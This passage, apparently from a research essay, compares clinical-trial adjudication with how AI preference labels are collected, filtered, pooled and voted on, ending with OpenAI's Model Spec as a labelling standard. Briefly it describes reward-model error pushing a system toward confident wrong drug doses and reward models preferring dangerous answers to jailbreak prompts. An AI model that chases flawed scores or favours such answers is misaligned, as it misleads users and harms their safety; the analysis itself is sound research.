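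Committees change labels much more often when the question calls for more judgment. The ENOS trial tested a skin patch containing glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in patients with acute stroke. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) compared how the trial's local doctors and central reviewers classified patients' serious medical problems after treatment. The doctors and reviewers agreed on the type of problem 88% of the time (kappa 0.85), but agreed on whether the treatment had caused it only 56% of the time (weighted kappa 0.31).

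The five possible answers about cause ran from "definitely not" to "definitely". About three quarters of the disagreements were between "definitely not" and "unlikely", a difference that would rarely change a decision. When the researchers grouped "probably" with "definitely" and combined all the other answers, agreement rose to 99%. But the local doctors had rated only 27 problems as "probably" or "definitely" caused by the treatment, and the central reviewers agreed on just 12. The 99% comes mostly from cases in which neither side suspected the treatment.

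Central review didn't change ENOS's overall safety result, but it did change which differences were significant. Local doctors reported recurrent strokes in 57 patients with the patch and 32 without it, a significant difference. The reviewers reported 47 and 35, which was not significant. They also reported more extensions of the original stroke in the patch group than the doctors had, which made the difference in extensions significant. The combined totals for recurrence and extension were similar, at 107 against 69 from the doctors and 106 against 72 from the reviewers. The doctors and reviewers therefore largely agreed about how many patients had got worse but classified some of the events differently.

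### When everyone knows the treatment

The case for committees is strongest in open-label trials, where doctors and patients know who received which treatment. Godolphin and colleagues recommend committees mainly for these trials, although none of the stroke trials they reviewed would have reached a different conclusion without one.

The Cochrane figures give this recommendation some support. When local assessors were blinded, the ratio was 1.00. In two trials, the local assessors knew the treatment and the committee assessed events that had been identified independently. The ratio in those trials was 0.76, which suggests that the local assessors had exaggerated the benefit. In ten trials where the committee reviewed only events that unblinded assessors had identified, the ratio was 1.11. The three groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but each group's confidence interval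 included 1. The 0.76 estimate is also weak because it comes from only two trials.

If unblinded doctors overlook mild strokes in treated patients, a committee that reviews only reported events can't correct the bias. That would explain a ratio near 1 in the ten trials, but not a ratio above 1.

Cancer trials provide a larger sample. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local and central assessments of how long patients lived without their cancer worsening. Local assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 5%, with a ratio of 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) across 92 reports. They didn't exaggerate how often tumours shrank. The real bias in time without worsening may be larger, because sponsors have little reason to publish conflicting results, and only 62% of the reports that described both kinds of assessment for this outcome published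 both results.

Some open-label trials show no sign of bias. In MR CLEAN, which tested the removal of clots from blocked brain arteries, a research nurse telephoned all 500 patients to score their disability. The nurse wasn't told who had received the procedure, but patients could reveal it. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a blinded committee changed 10.6% of the scores, about equally in both groups. The odds ratio for a better outcome was 1.60 with the nurse's scores and 1.67 with the committee's. However, the committee worked from the nurse's written reports, so any bias in those reports could have affected both sets of scores.

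The committee in a nine-country stroke trial used video or audio recordings instead. According to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central scores differed for 25.8% of patients, but neither set showed a clear effect for any of the three drugs tested. Metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, came close, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (0.54 to 1.00) using local scores and 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) using central ones.

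### Hiding which model wrote an answer

The trial evidence suggests that AI developers should look for bias shared by many annotators before they pay for second opinions to catch random errors. Suppose annotators compare a new model with an old one on 10,000 pairs of answers, and the two models are equally good. With only random errors, each model wins about 5,000 times. If the annotators know which answers come from the new model, and this switches just 2% of all choices to that model, it wins by about 5,200 to 4,800. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

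The simplest protection is to hide the models' names and randomise the order of the answers before anyone labels them. Doing this later is less effective because, as *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns, no statistical method can reliably remove such bias once it is in the data. A second annotator who sees the same model names may share the first one's bias.

Annotators may still recognise a model by its style. Trials have a similar problem when side effects reveal the treatment. In the cancer trial that Sjoquist and colleagues studied, researchers worried that a rash would show who was taking the drug. van der Ende and colleagues suggest asking assessors to guess each patient's treatment. If blinding works in a trial with two treatments, they shouldn't be right significantly more than half the time.

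A developer could ask annotators to guess which model wrote each answer, but correct guesses would not necessarily show that they recognised a model's style. If the new model is better, annotators who assume that the better answer is the new one will often guess correctly. Asking for the guess before they judge quality would reduce this problem but might make them think about the models' identities.

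Hiding names can't remove a bias toward something in the answer itself, such as length or a confident tone. A developer could test for a length bias by padding some answers without adding information and checking whether annotators choose them more often. If they do, a committee with the same bias would only confirm their choices.

### Why a training set is not a trial

A trial combines thousands of labels into one estimate of a treatment's effect. If doctors at one hospital misdiagnose 15 strokes, and the errors fall evenly between the two groups, the estimate hardly changes. The assessors' mistakes also don't change the drug itself.

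A reward model scores individual answers, and training then changes the AI system to raise those scores. Suppose 20 of 10,000 comparisons concern drug doses, and in 15 of them the annotators chose a confident answer with the wrong dose. Correcting those labels would change any overall win rate by at most 0.15 percentage points. But those 15 labels may be most of what the reward model learns about doses. If it scores confident wrong answers highly, training can push the AI system to write more of them.

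Even purely random errors can cause trouble when a system searches for high scores. If a reward model scores 100 equally good styles of answer, each with a random error drawn with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors average out to about zero, as they would in a trial. But the highest-scoring style will typically score about 1.25 too high, because it has the largest positive error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.25 over a style with no error predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring style 78% of the time, when in fact they have no preference. Training would favour that style for no benefit, and if it were slightly worse than the others, the answers would get worse as their scores rose.

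The ratio of 1.00 across 47 trials therefore can't show that adjudication would be wasted on preference data. A direct test would train one reward model on the original labels and another on adjudicated labels, then use each to train a copy of the same AI system. New annotators could then compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which.

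## Experiments on discussing, filtering and keeping disagreement

A limited search found no study that trained one AI system on adjudicated preference comparisons and another on the original labels. Researchers have tested the two steps separately. Some asked crowd workers to discuss disputed labels, usually on tasks with known answers. Others trained AI systems after dropping, reversing or keeping the disputed labels in a dataset.

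### Discussion among crowd workers

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 crowd workers label and discuss text in two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The other was to decide, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. The workers' first labels were more divided on sarcasm, where they were on average about as mixed as a 72:28 split, compared with 85:15 for the rule-based task.

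The work had four stages, an hour apart. Each worker first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence. Software then formed groups of three with one dissenter each, and the members explained their choices in a group chat under pseudonyms. After a second round of chat, each worker privately chose a final label or a third option, "irresolvable". In the last stage, they saw each other's choices. The private vote and the third option made it easier to keep disagreeing, but the payment rewarded unanimity, because the researchers offered 50 cents for each case on which the whole group gave the correct answer.

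Discussion made individual workers more accurate on the rule-based task, where 25 sentences had known answers. In one control group, 24 workers reconsidered their labels with no new information. In another, 26 workers saw the other labels but couldn't discuss them. Neither group improved significantly, so exchanging reasons seems to matter more than learning that someone disagrees, although a modest effect could have gone undetected in groups this small. The analysis left out labels that workers changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some hard cases from the score. It also scored each worker separately, so it can't show that discussion was more accurate than a majority vote.

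After the discussion, workers chose reasons for their disagreement from a list. When everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of reaching agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. The same comparison gave a little under a quarter for an unclear definition and for contradictory evidence. This fits the expectation that discussion can correct oversights but can't remove differences in values. However, workers probably knew whether their group was stuck by the time they chose a reason, so some may have called a case subjective because the discussion had failed.

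Disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes about the written rule. Their odds of resolution were 1.8 times as high, other things being equal, though the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who used subject matter alone to decide which disputes to send to discussion might therefore choose badly. Sarcasm also isn't subjective in the way a preference is, because the person who wrote the review knows whether they were joking.

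Schaekermann and colleagues concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups that began with a two-to-one split adopted the majority's label only about half the time. The remaining groups included some that stayed divided, so this result doesn't show how often a majority pressured a correct dissenter into agreeing. The researchers were also surprised that groups whose members wrote similar amounts agreed less often, and were less often right when they did agree. Perhaps when one member wrote more than the others, it was because that member had noticed the decisive detail and was explaining it.

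### Arguments that change labels

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested a cheaper form of argument in which workers never meet. A worker answers a question and writes a reason, then reads someone else's reason for the opposite answer and may change their own answer. The task was again to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place, under rules such as counting national officials as residents of the country they serve.

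Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time, while those who also had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time before reading a counterargument and 71% afterwards. More than half of the improvement came before workers read a counterargument, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the two groups attracted different people. If the effect is real, asking annotators to write a reason for each preference would be a cheap first step.

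The full procedure also selected workers who wrote in complex sentences. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method in the Dawid-Skene family at the same cost. The researchers' choice of questions favoured argument. Earlier workers had found all 20 especially hard, so a vote was likely to fail. The correct answer to all 20 was also "yes", so any procedure that made workers more likely to answer "yes" would have looked more accurate.

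Persuasive arguments were not always correct. When Drapeau and colleagues wrote the counterarguments, workers changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were not detectably more likely to be corrections. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer as corrected a wrong one. The researchers could see this because they knew the answers, but in a discussion of which reply is kinder, it could go unnoticed.

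In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) let workers who disagreed argue in pairs by live chat. A worker could later argue about the same question with someone else, so a minority view could spread if workers kept finding it convincing. Another group read a single counterargument instead, on mostly the same questions about residence. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points in the chat group and 6.8 points in the other, but the groups had only 38 and 12 workers. Each chat took 225 seconds of worker time on average, against 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering.

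The same team tried the earlier study's preference for complex writers in a pilot, but it didn't improve the quality of the work, so they trained workers to recognise a good argument instead. In a second experiment, 12 workers solved word puzzles with seven to ten possible answers, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. The researchers had written each puzzle to have one best answer and checked it with expert testers. Discussion works very well on such puzzles because people recognise the solution once somebody explains it, much as a retina specialist recognises a missed haemorrhage.

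Live argument requires two annotators to be online together. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the second person with a language model that asks Socratic questions, so each annotator can work at any time. But using one model to question every annotator poses a particular risk for preference data, because any bias in the model could become an error they all share.

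### Supplying context before discussion

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested a way to tell items that need more context from items that need discussion. Each worker marked the range of scores they would accept instead of giving one score. If two workers both mark 2 to 8, both are unsure, which Chen and Zhang called ambiguity. If one marks 2 to 3 and the other marks 7 to 8, both are sure but their ranges conflict, which Chen and Zhang called disagreement.

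Workers used this method to rate how closely pairs of words were related and how toxic Wikipedia comments were. The researchers added context by supplying an example sentence for each word, or the comment being replied to. Small groups discussed items and wrote general guidelines, which new workers then followed. The new workers faced no pressure to agree with colleagues, so any rise in agreement came from the guidelines.

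In the tenth of items with the most ambiguity, context reduced ambiguity by 21% for words and 26% for comments. In the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for words and 11% for comments. Each tenth contained only five items, and about five workers rated each item under each condition. Extreme scores are usually less extreme when measured again, so some of the reduction might have happened without the context or guidelines. But in each group, the other remedy produced no significant reduction, which suggests that matching the remedy to the problem helped.

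Applying the guidelines to every item had no significant effect on either measure. Context reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang also simulated applying the matching remedy to only the worst items. Both averages fell, but not significantly. The evidence therefore supports discussing the most disputed cases more strongly than it supports discussing every case.

The guidelines also show that agreement can rise because a group has decided for everyone else. One guideline was not to count statements about policies as toxic. That may be a sensible rule, but workers can follow it without changing their minds.

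Annotators could use the range method on the HelpSteer3 scale, marking a range between −3 and 3 instead of a single score. An annotator who marks −2 to 2 has no clear preference or lacks the information to form one. Two annotators who mark −3 to −2 and 2 to 3 disagree. Single scores would make these cases harder to tell apart.

### Dropping and reversing labels

Many experiments on disputed training data use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an AI system on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) used DPO to test removing careless users, by estimating how attentive each user is and training only on the choices of those above a threshold. A low threshold leaves careless choices in the data, while a high one leaves too few examples. The researchers measured success by how often the trained system's answers beat the original system's.

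The filter worked less well when neither of the two models that wrote the answers was clearly better. Attentive users were then harder to identify, and the results fell further behind those of an ideal filter based on each user's true attentiveness, which nobody knows for real users. The filter may also misclassify an attentive user with unusual tastes as careless, as the Dawid-Skene model can.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that Llama and Qwen models did better on almost all benchmarks when trained without the pairs where an independent reward model disagreed with the recorded preference. In UltraFeedback, one of the datasets with such pairs, the labels came from scores by GPT-4, which often gave both answers the same score. People agreed with these labels only 59% to 68% of the time. In that dataset, the filter removed pairs on which two AI systems disagreed, so the improvement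 is weak evidence for dropping pairs on which people disagree.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reversed labels instead of only dropping them. It kept a label if two reward models agreed with it and flipped the label if the models disagreed with it. It then compared the results with human judgments and repeated the test with two older reward models, each used alone.

| Who decided | Human agreement with kept labels | Human agreement with flipped labels |
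|---|---|---|
| The project's two reward models together | 86% | 92% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |

The 92% agreement with the flipped labels suggests that nearly everyone preferred the answer the original label had rejected, so most of those original labels were probably errors. If they had reflected the tastes of a 30% minority, a randomly chosen person would have agreed with the flipped label only 70% of the time. The older models flipped many labels on which people were much more evenly divided, or on which the original label was right.

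This reasoning assumes that the people who checked the labels had the same range of tastes as the system's users, but people who follow one project's guidelines may agree with each other more than users would. The test is still useful for any developer who plans to relabel data. If independent people agree with only 60% or 70% of the changes, the developer may be overruling a substantial minority.

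### Using every rating

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement using the same human ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI answers to prompts about gender. Some answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each answer for toxicity on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed on about 85% of answers.

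The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on each of five versions of the data. They had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers before and after training. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

| Ratings used in training | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
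| Majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that voting suppresses it. This conclusion is doubtful because averaging the ratings, which combines three opinions into one number and discards the disagreement, worked about as well as keeping them all.

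The clearest comparison is between the average and the first person's rating, because both provide one label for each of the same 1,761 answers. The average did much better, which is good evidence for collecting several opinions, though the improvement could come simply from reducing random errors. The poor result for unanimous ratings may come largely from having so few of them. Majority voting is also at a disadvantage on a five-point scale, since three people can easily choose three different scores.

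A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that the people whose ratings a majority vote would discard preferred the resulting model. The researchers would have needed to ask them. Some had presumably rated the answers as less toxic than the majority did, and might have found the new model too cautious.

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. That is less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. People within each group disagreed a great deal, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so training a separate model for each group would still involve combining many conflicting opinions.

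Toxicity also fell less when the researchers reduced the rating scale from five points to two, by 0.198 instead of 0.242. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it lost some data as well as detail.

### Training on the split

A developer who keeps all the labels still has to decide how the AI system should use them. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes DPO training on conflicting preferences with two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. The models increasingly favoured the answers the majority chose. For the minority's choices, the margin in favour of the chosen answer stayed negative and became more negative.

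If two groups prefer opposite answers in the same pair, one group's margin must fall as the other's rises. A negative margin for the minority is therefore not a sign of faulty training. In the earlier example of a 70:30 split, the best-fitting scores put the minority's answer 0.85 below the majority's. This becomes a problem when the AI system starts to pursue high scores.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, the new probabilities satisfy:

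P(A) / P(B) = exp((rA - rB) / penalty strength)

With a penalty strength of 1, the system writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, matching the split among the people who labelled the pair. With a strength of 0.1, it writes A about 4,800 times as often as B. The split can therefore almost disappear from the system's answers even when the reward model represents it accurately.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training a language model directly on data about how people divide over each question about values, so that its answers divide in the same way. This suits a model that has to represent a population, for example in a simulated survey.

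A system that varies its responses to match the mix of preferences in a population can satisfy fewer individual users than one that always follows the majority. Suppose 70% of people want kind feedback on a business plan and 30% want blunt feedback. A system that is always kind gives 70% of them what they want. A system that is kind 70% of the time, at random, satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system that asks the user, or follows a stated preference, could do better than either. Researchers call a system steerable if it can adopt a perspective on request.

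Another approach is to keep the disagreement inside the reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a probability for every score on a scale, instead of the single score an ordinary reward model gives. The paper reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. It also argues that a distribution with two peaks can represent annotators who disagree, but the benchmark results don't test this.

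The method also treats the scores of the two replies as independent, so it loses track of which scores came from the same person. Suppose half of all people give the blunt reply 9 and the kind reply 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both replies then have the same distribution of scores. If the model draws a score for each reply independently, it gets a tie half the time, although everyone prefers one reply to the other. A model of individual annotators could keep each person's two scores together.

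The test set can hide the benefit of all these methods. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and one reward model predicts 70% for A while another predicts 100%. If the test records only the majority's choice, the overconfident model makes no error and looks better. If the test includes everyone's choices, the average squared error is 0.21 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. A test restricted to strong preferences, like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, can also hide the benefit because it leaves out many of the pairs on which people waver.

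Choosing a single winner can create a ranking that people didn't express. In the Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues found that the first of three answers won on 57 prompts and the third on 14, but a majority accepted the first answer on 79 prompts and the third on 73. Ties are common when three judges give yes-or-no ratings, and the study broke them with an arbitrary rule. That rule probably explains some of the first answer's lead, since people accepted the second answer more often overall.

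### A trial of adjudicated preferences

*PRD* (2023), in which AI models discussed which of two answers was better, is the closest study to a trial of adjudication on preference comparisons. In one published discussion, GPT-3.5 changed its choice to match Claude-1's. People labelled some of the same comparisons and could explain their choices, but the discussions were between models, so they can't show whether people would correct errors, change their preferences or defer to each other.

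A trial with people could start by having three annotators label each pair alone and write a reason. The researchers would then randomly assign each disputed pair to one of four procedures. They would assign a sample of unanimous pairs the same way to look for shared errors.

| Procedure | What happens next |
|---|---|
| More votes | New annotators label the pair alone |
| Labels only | The original annotators see each other's labels and reconsider |
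| Discussion | They also exchange written reasons anonymously |
| More information | They receive a fact-check and a description of the user, but no reasons from colleagues |

Comparing discussion with labels alone, and then with more votes, would show whether the reasons matter and whether discussion is a better use of the same annotator time. Annotators in every group could record that both answers are acceptable or that the dispute has no resolution.

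A few weeks later, the annotators would label the pairs again in private. Those who had changed a label because they learned that an answer contained a false claim would probably keep the new label, while those who had given way to a colleague might return to their original one. A second panel should also discuss some of the pairs, as in the chest X-ray study.

To measure the effect on AI systems, the researchers would train one system for each procedure, repeat the training several times to allow for chance, and run the blind comparison proposed earlier. Some prompts should test facts that a specialist can check, and others should allow accurate answers that differ only in tone or length. The researchers should publish every person's choice so that readers can see whether a minority is worse off even when the majority benefits.

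The trial would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one system 53% of the time, and more if each person judged many answers. A smaller trial could leave out the training and still test whether annotators keep their revised labels. If they keep them on questions of fact but return to their old choices on questions of tone, developers would have a reason to adjudicate disputes about fact and record the split on tone.

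## Whether a preference comparison has a right answer

Adjudication only makes sense if the question has a right answer. When pathologists disagree about a biopsy, more tissue or the patient's later health can in principle show who was wrong. But two people who disagree about whether a blunt reply is better than a gentle one may each be reporting what they want, and in that case no test could show that either is mistaken.

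Medical labels are partly conventions too, since ophthalmologists chose where "mild" retinopathy ends and "moderate" begins. But doctors can test the convention, for example by checking whether patients with the higher grade lose their sight more often. No comparable test exists for the claim that annotators should prefer blunt replies.

Preference comparisons also differ in the question put to annotators. "Which answer do you prefer?" is about the annotator's own preference, on which they are the authority unless they misclick or miss a fact. "Which answer gives the correct dose?" is a question about medicine. "Which answer is better?" can be read either way, and annotators have to decide for themselves which meaning is intended.

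### The case for keeping every label

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that legitimate disagreement between annotators, which they call human label variation, is valuable in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself"). By their account, researchers first treated disagreement as noise because early tasks, such as finding names in a text, seemed to have one correct solution. Later researchers found that disagreement about subjects like hate speech could improve their models. Xu and colleagues think datasets should now preserve the variety of human values whether or not this makes a model more accurate, because people ask AI systems for advice and the systems can influence political beliefs.

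This is a strong form of perspectivism, the view that datasets should record annotators' differing perspectives instead of merging them. In practice, Xu and colleagues mainly want developers to publish every annotator's label. They also want developers to recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, with quotas based on the population the system will serve, and to let annotators record ties. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest copying courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions.

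Developers should want individual labels to be published even if they believe that every comparison has a right answer and that disagreement has no value in itself. They can use the labels to calculate a majority vote or fit a Dawid-Skene model, but they can't recover the labels from a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues needed the individual labels to study the disagreements in HelpSteer2.

The weak point in Xu and colleagues' position is error. They don't want to preserve labels that come from carelessness or misread instructions, so they need a way to tell these from sincere differences. They cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that error explains less than a quarter of the disagreements, but researchers made that estimate by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. Xu and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet separate the two reliably, even with annotators' written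 reasons. Until someone can, a dataset that keeps every label will also keep mistaken ones, such as votes from people who overlooked a wrong sum.

### How pooling labels becomes a voting rule

A developer who pools everyone's labels to train one reward model has already chosen a way to settle disagreements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that method. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or how they understood the question.

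Their example has three groups of people and three options. Suppose the options are three accurate replies to the person with the hopeless business plan. Each number is how much one group values one reply.

| Share of people | Blunt | Tactful | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The blunt reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the tactful reply beats the gentle one by 90 to 10. A majority ranks the blunt reply first, and it has by far the highest average value. But a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the tactful reply highest.

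The reason is that the model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The tactful reply wins 40% of the time against the blunt one and 90% against the gentle one, for an average of 65%. The blunt reply averages 60% and the gentle one 25%. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as tying with itself, which changes the figures but not the order.)

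Training the reward model adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual average win rate, so the answer with the higher average gets the higher score. Here the best fit scores the tactful reply 0.15 above the blunt one, which predicts that 54% of people prefer the tactful reply, although only 40% do. If the AI system is then trained to get high scores, with a penalty strength of 0.1 in the earlier formula, it will write the tactful reply about four times as often as the blunt one.

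Small decisions about the data can change the winner. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the blunt reply comes first because it wins both of its contests. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this apparently routine step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Removing the gentle reply also makes the blunt one win, by 60 to 40, although few people wanted the gentle reply. Adding a second, nearly identical gentle reply raises the tactful reply's average to 73%. Halpern and colleagues worry about the effect of near-duplicates because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

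A Borda winner can still be a reasonable choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, though critics say it rewards blandness. In the example, the blunt reply has the highest average value only because the 60% care so much. If the other 40% had hated it intensely, the tactful reply could have been the best compromise, even though every comparison would have come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no amount of comparison data can reliably show which option has the highest average value.

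They illustrate the danger with an AI system that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poorer families. The system learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little reading but may keep a poorer student from going to college.

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons between all the answers and a separate score for each. Many preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the Borda winner is the majority's choice. The averaging then happens less directly, as the reward model generalises from one prompt to another, and the theorem can't be used to predict the result. InstructGPT's data came closer to the ideal case, because its contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time.

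The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% who like blunt replies all claimed to prefer the gentle reply to the tactful one, the tactful reply's average would fall to 35%, and the blunt reply would win. Paid annotators have little reason to lie, but users who know that their feedback is used for training might.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

Economists and philosophers have worked on such problems for decades in social choice theory, the study of how a group should turn its members' preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers use this theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. The paper includes an example with 23 voters and three options.

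| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The third method, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head contests. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

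Each option wins under one of the three methods. No voter has made a mistake, so even if an adjudicator reviewed every ballot, there would still be no correct winner.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when people rank three or more options, the only methods of combining their rankings that meet three conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The method must always produce a consistent ranking, put A above B if everyone does, and rank A against B using only people's views on A and B. A senior reader with the final say on every label is a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is reasonable for labeling a retinal photograph but not for judging tone.

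Conitzer and colleagues also suggest choosing annotators the way some governments choose citizens' assemblies, by drawing a representative sample of the people a decision will affect. They note that groups can vote on facts as well as preferences, in the hope that many people together will miss less than one person would. But developers can't use voting theory to determine whether a dispute is about fact or preference, and for questions of fact, looking up the answer is usually better than counting votes.

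### Labelling by rule and recording opinion

In many comparisons, annotators can be wrong. They may not notice that the answer they chose contains a false statement, exceeds the user's word limit, or reveals something the developer's policy forbids.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a project should decide in advance whether annotators will apply a rule (prescriptive annotation) or give their opinions (descriptive annotation). A social media company that needs software to enforce its hate speech policy should label by rule, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should record opinions.

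They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their opinions, and they seem to have relied on their own views. Telling annotators that a rule exists is therefore not enough to raise agreement. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can set their opinions aside and apply someone else's standard but, as with the DSM criteria, it doesn't show that the standard is right.

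When annotators label by rule, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and adjudicators can find out which, but when annotators record their opinions, disagreement is part of the result. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, which is expensive. Three or four people can't show how a population divides over a reply, so publishing their individual labels preserves less of the public's variety than perspectivists might hope.

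Röttger and colleagues warn that if a project doesn't decide whether annotators should apply one standard or give their own opinions, the labels will neither follow one standard consistently nor show what people think. Anthropic's early chat data is arguably an example, because crowd workers used their own ideas of "helpful", but developers have used the labels to train models that score one answer as better for everyone.

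Pooling labels that answer different questions can also do harm. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in one part of Anthropic's data and the less harmful reply in another. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an AI system into giving a dangerous answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the dangerous answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for a model trained on both. Each label may have been a correct answer to the question the annotator saw, so adjudicating the labels one by one would not have fixed the problem.

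### OpenAI's Model Spec as a labelling guide

A developer who labels by rule needs a standard for how its models should behave. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observe that AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, although little independent guidance exists on how to write them. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is written mainly for human readers and isn't a manual for annotators. But the company trains its models to follow it and tests whether they do, so a person or an automated system has to judge whether answers comply.

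OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) sets a standard that would suit a labelling guide. Given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. The document also explains who can change each rule. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the firm safety limits. Users must ask explicitly to change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, but a hint in the conversation is enough to change tone or format.

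In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to people's preferences, and added advice on using past conversations to work out what a user wants.

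Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values in the new Spec often conflict. This probably makes some labels harder to adjudicate. Suppose a user asks for help with an angry email to their manager. One answer just drafts the email, and the other suggests waiting a day, then drafts it. The Spec allows the model to raise the possibility of regret "when appropriate", as long as it leaves the decision to the user. Two careful annotators could read that passage and still disagree about whether doing so is appropriate here. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the reader how to decide difficult cases.

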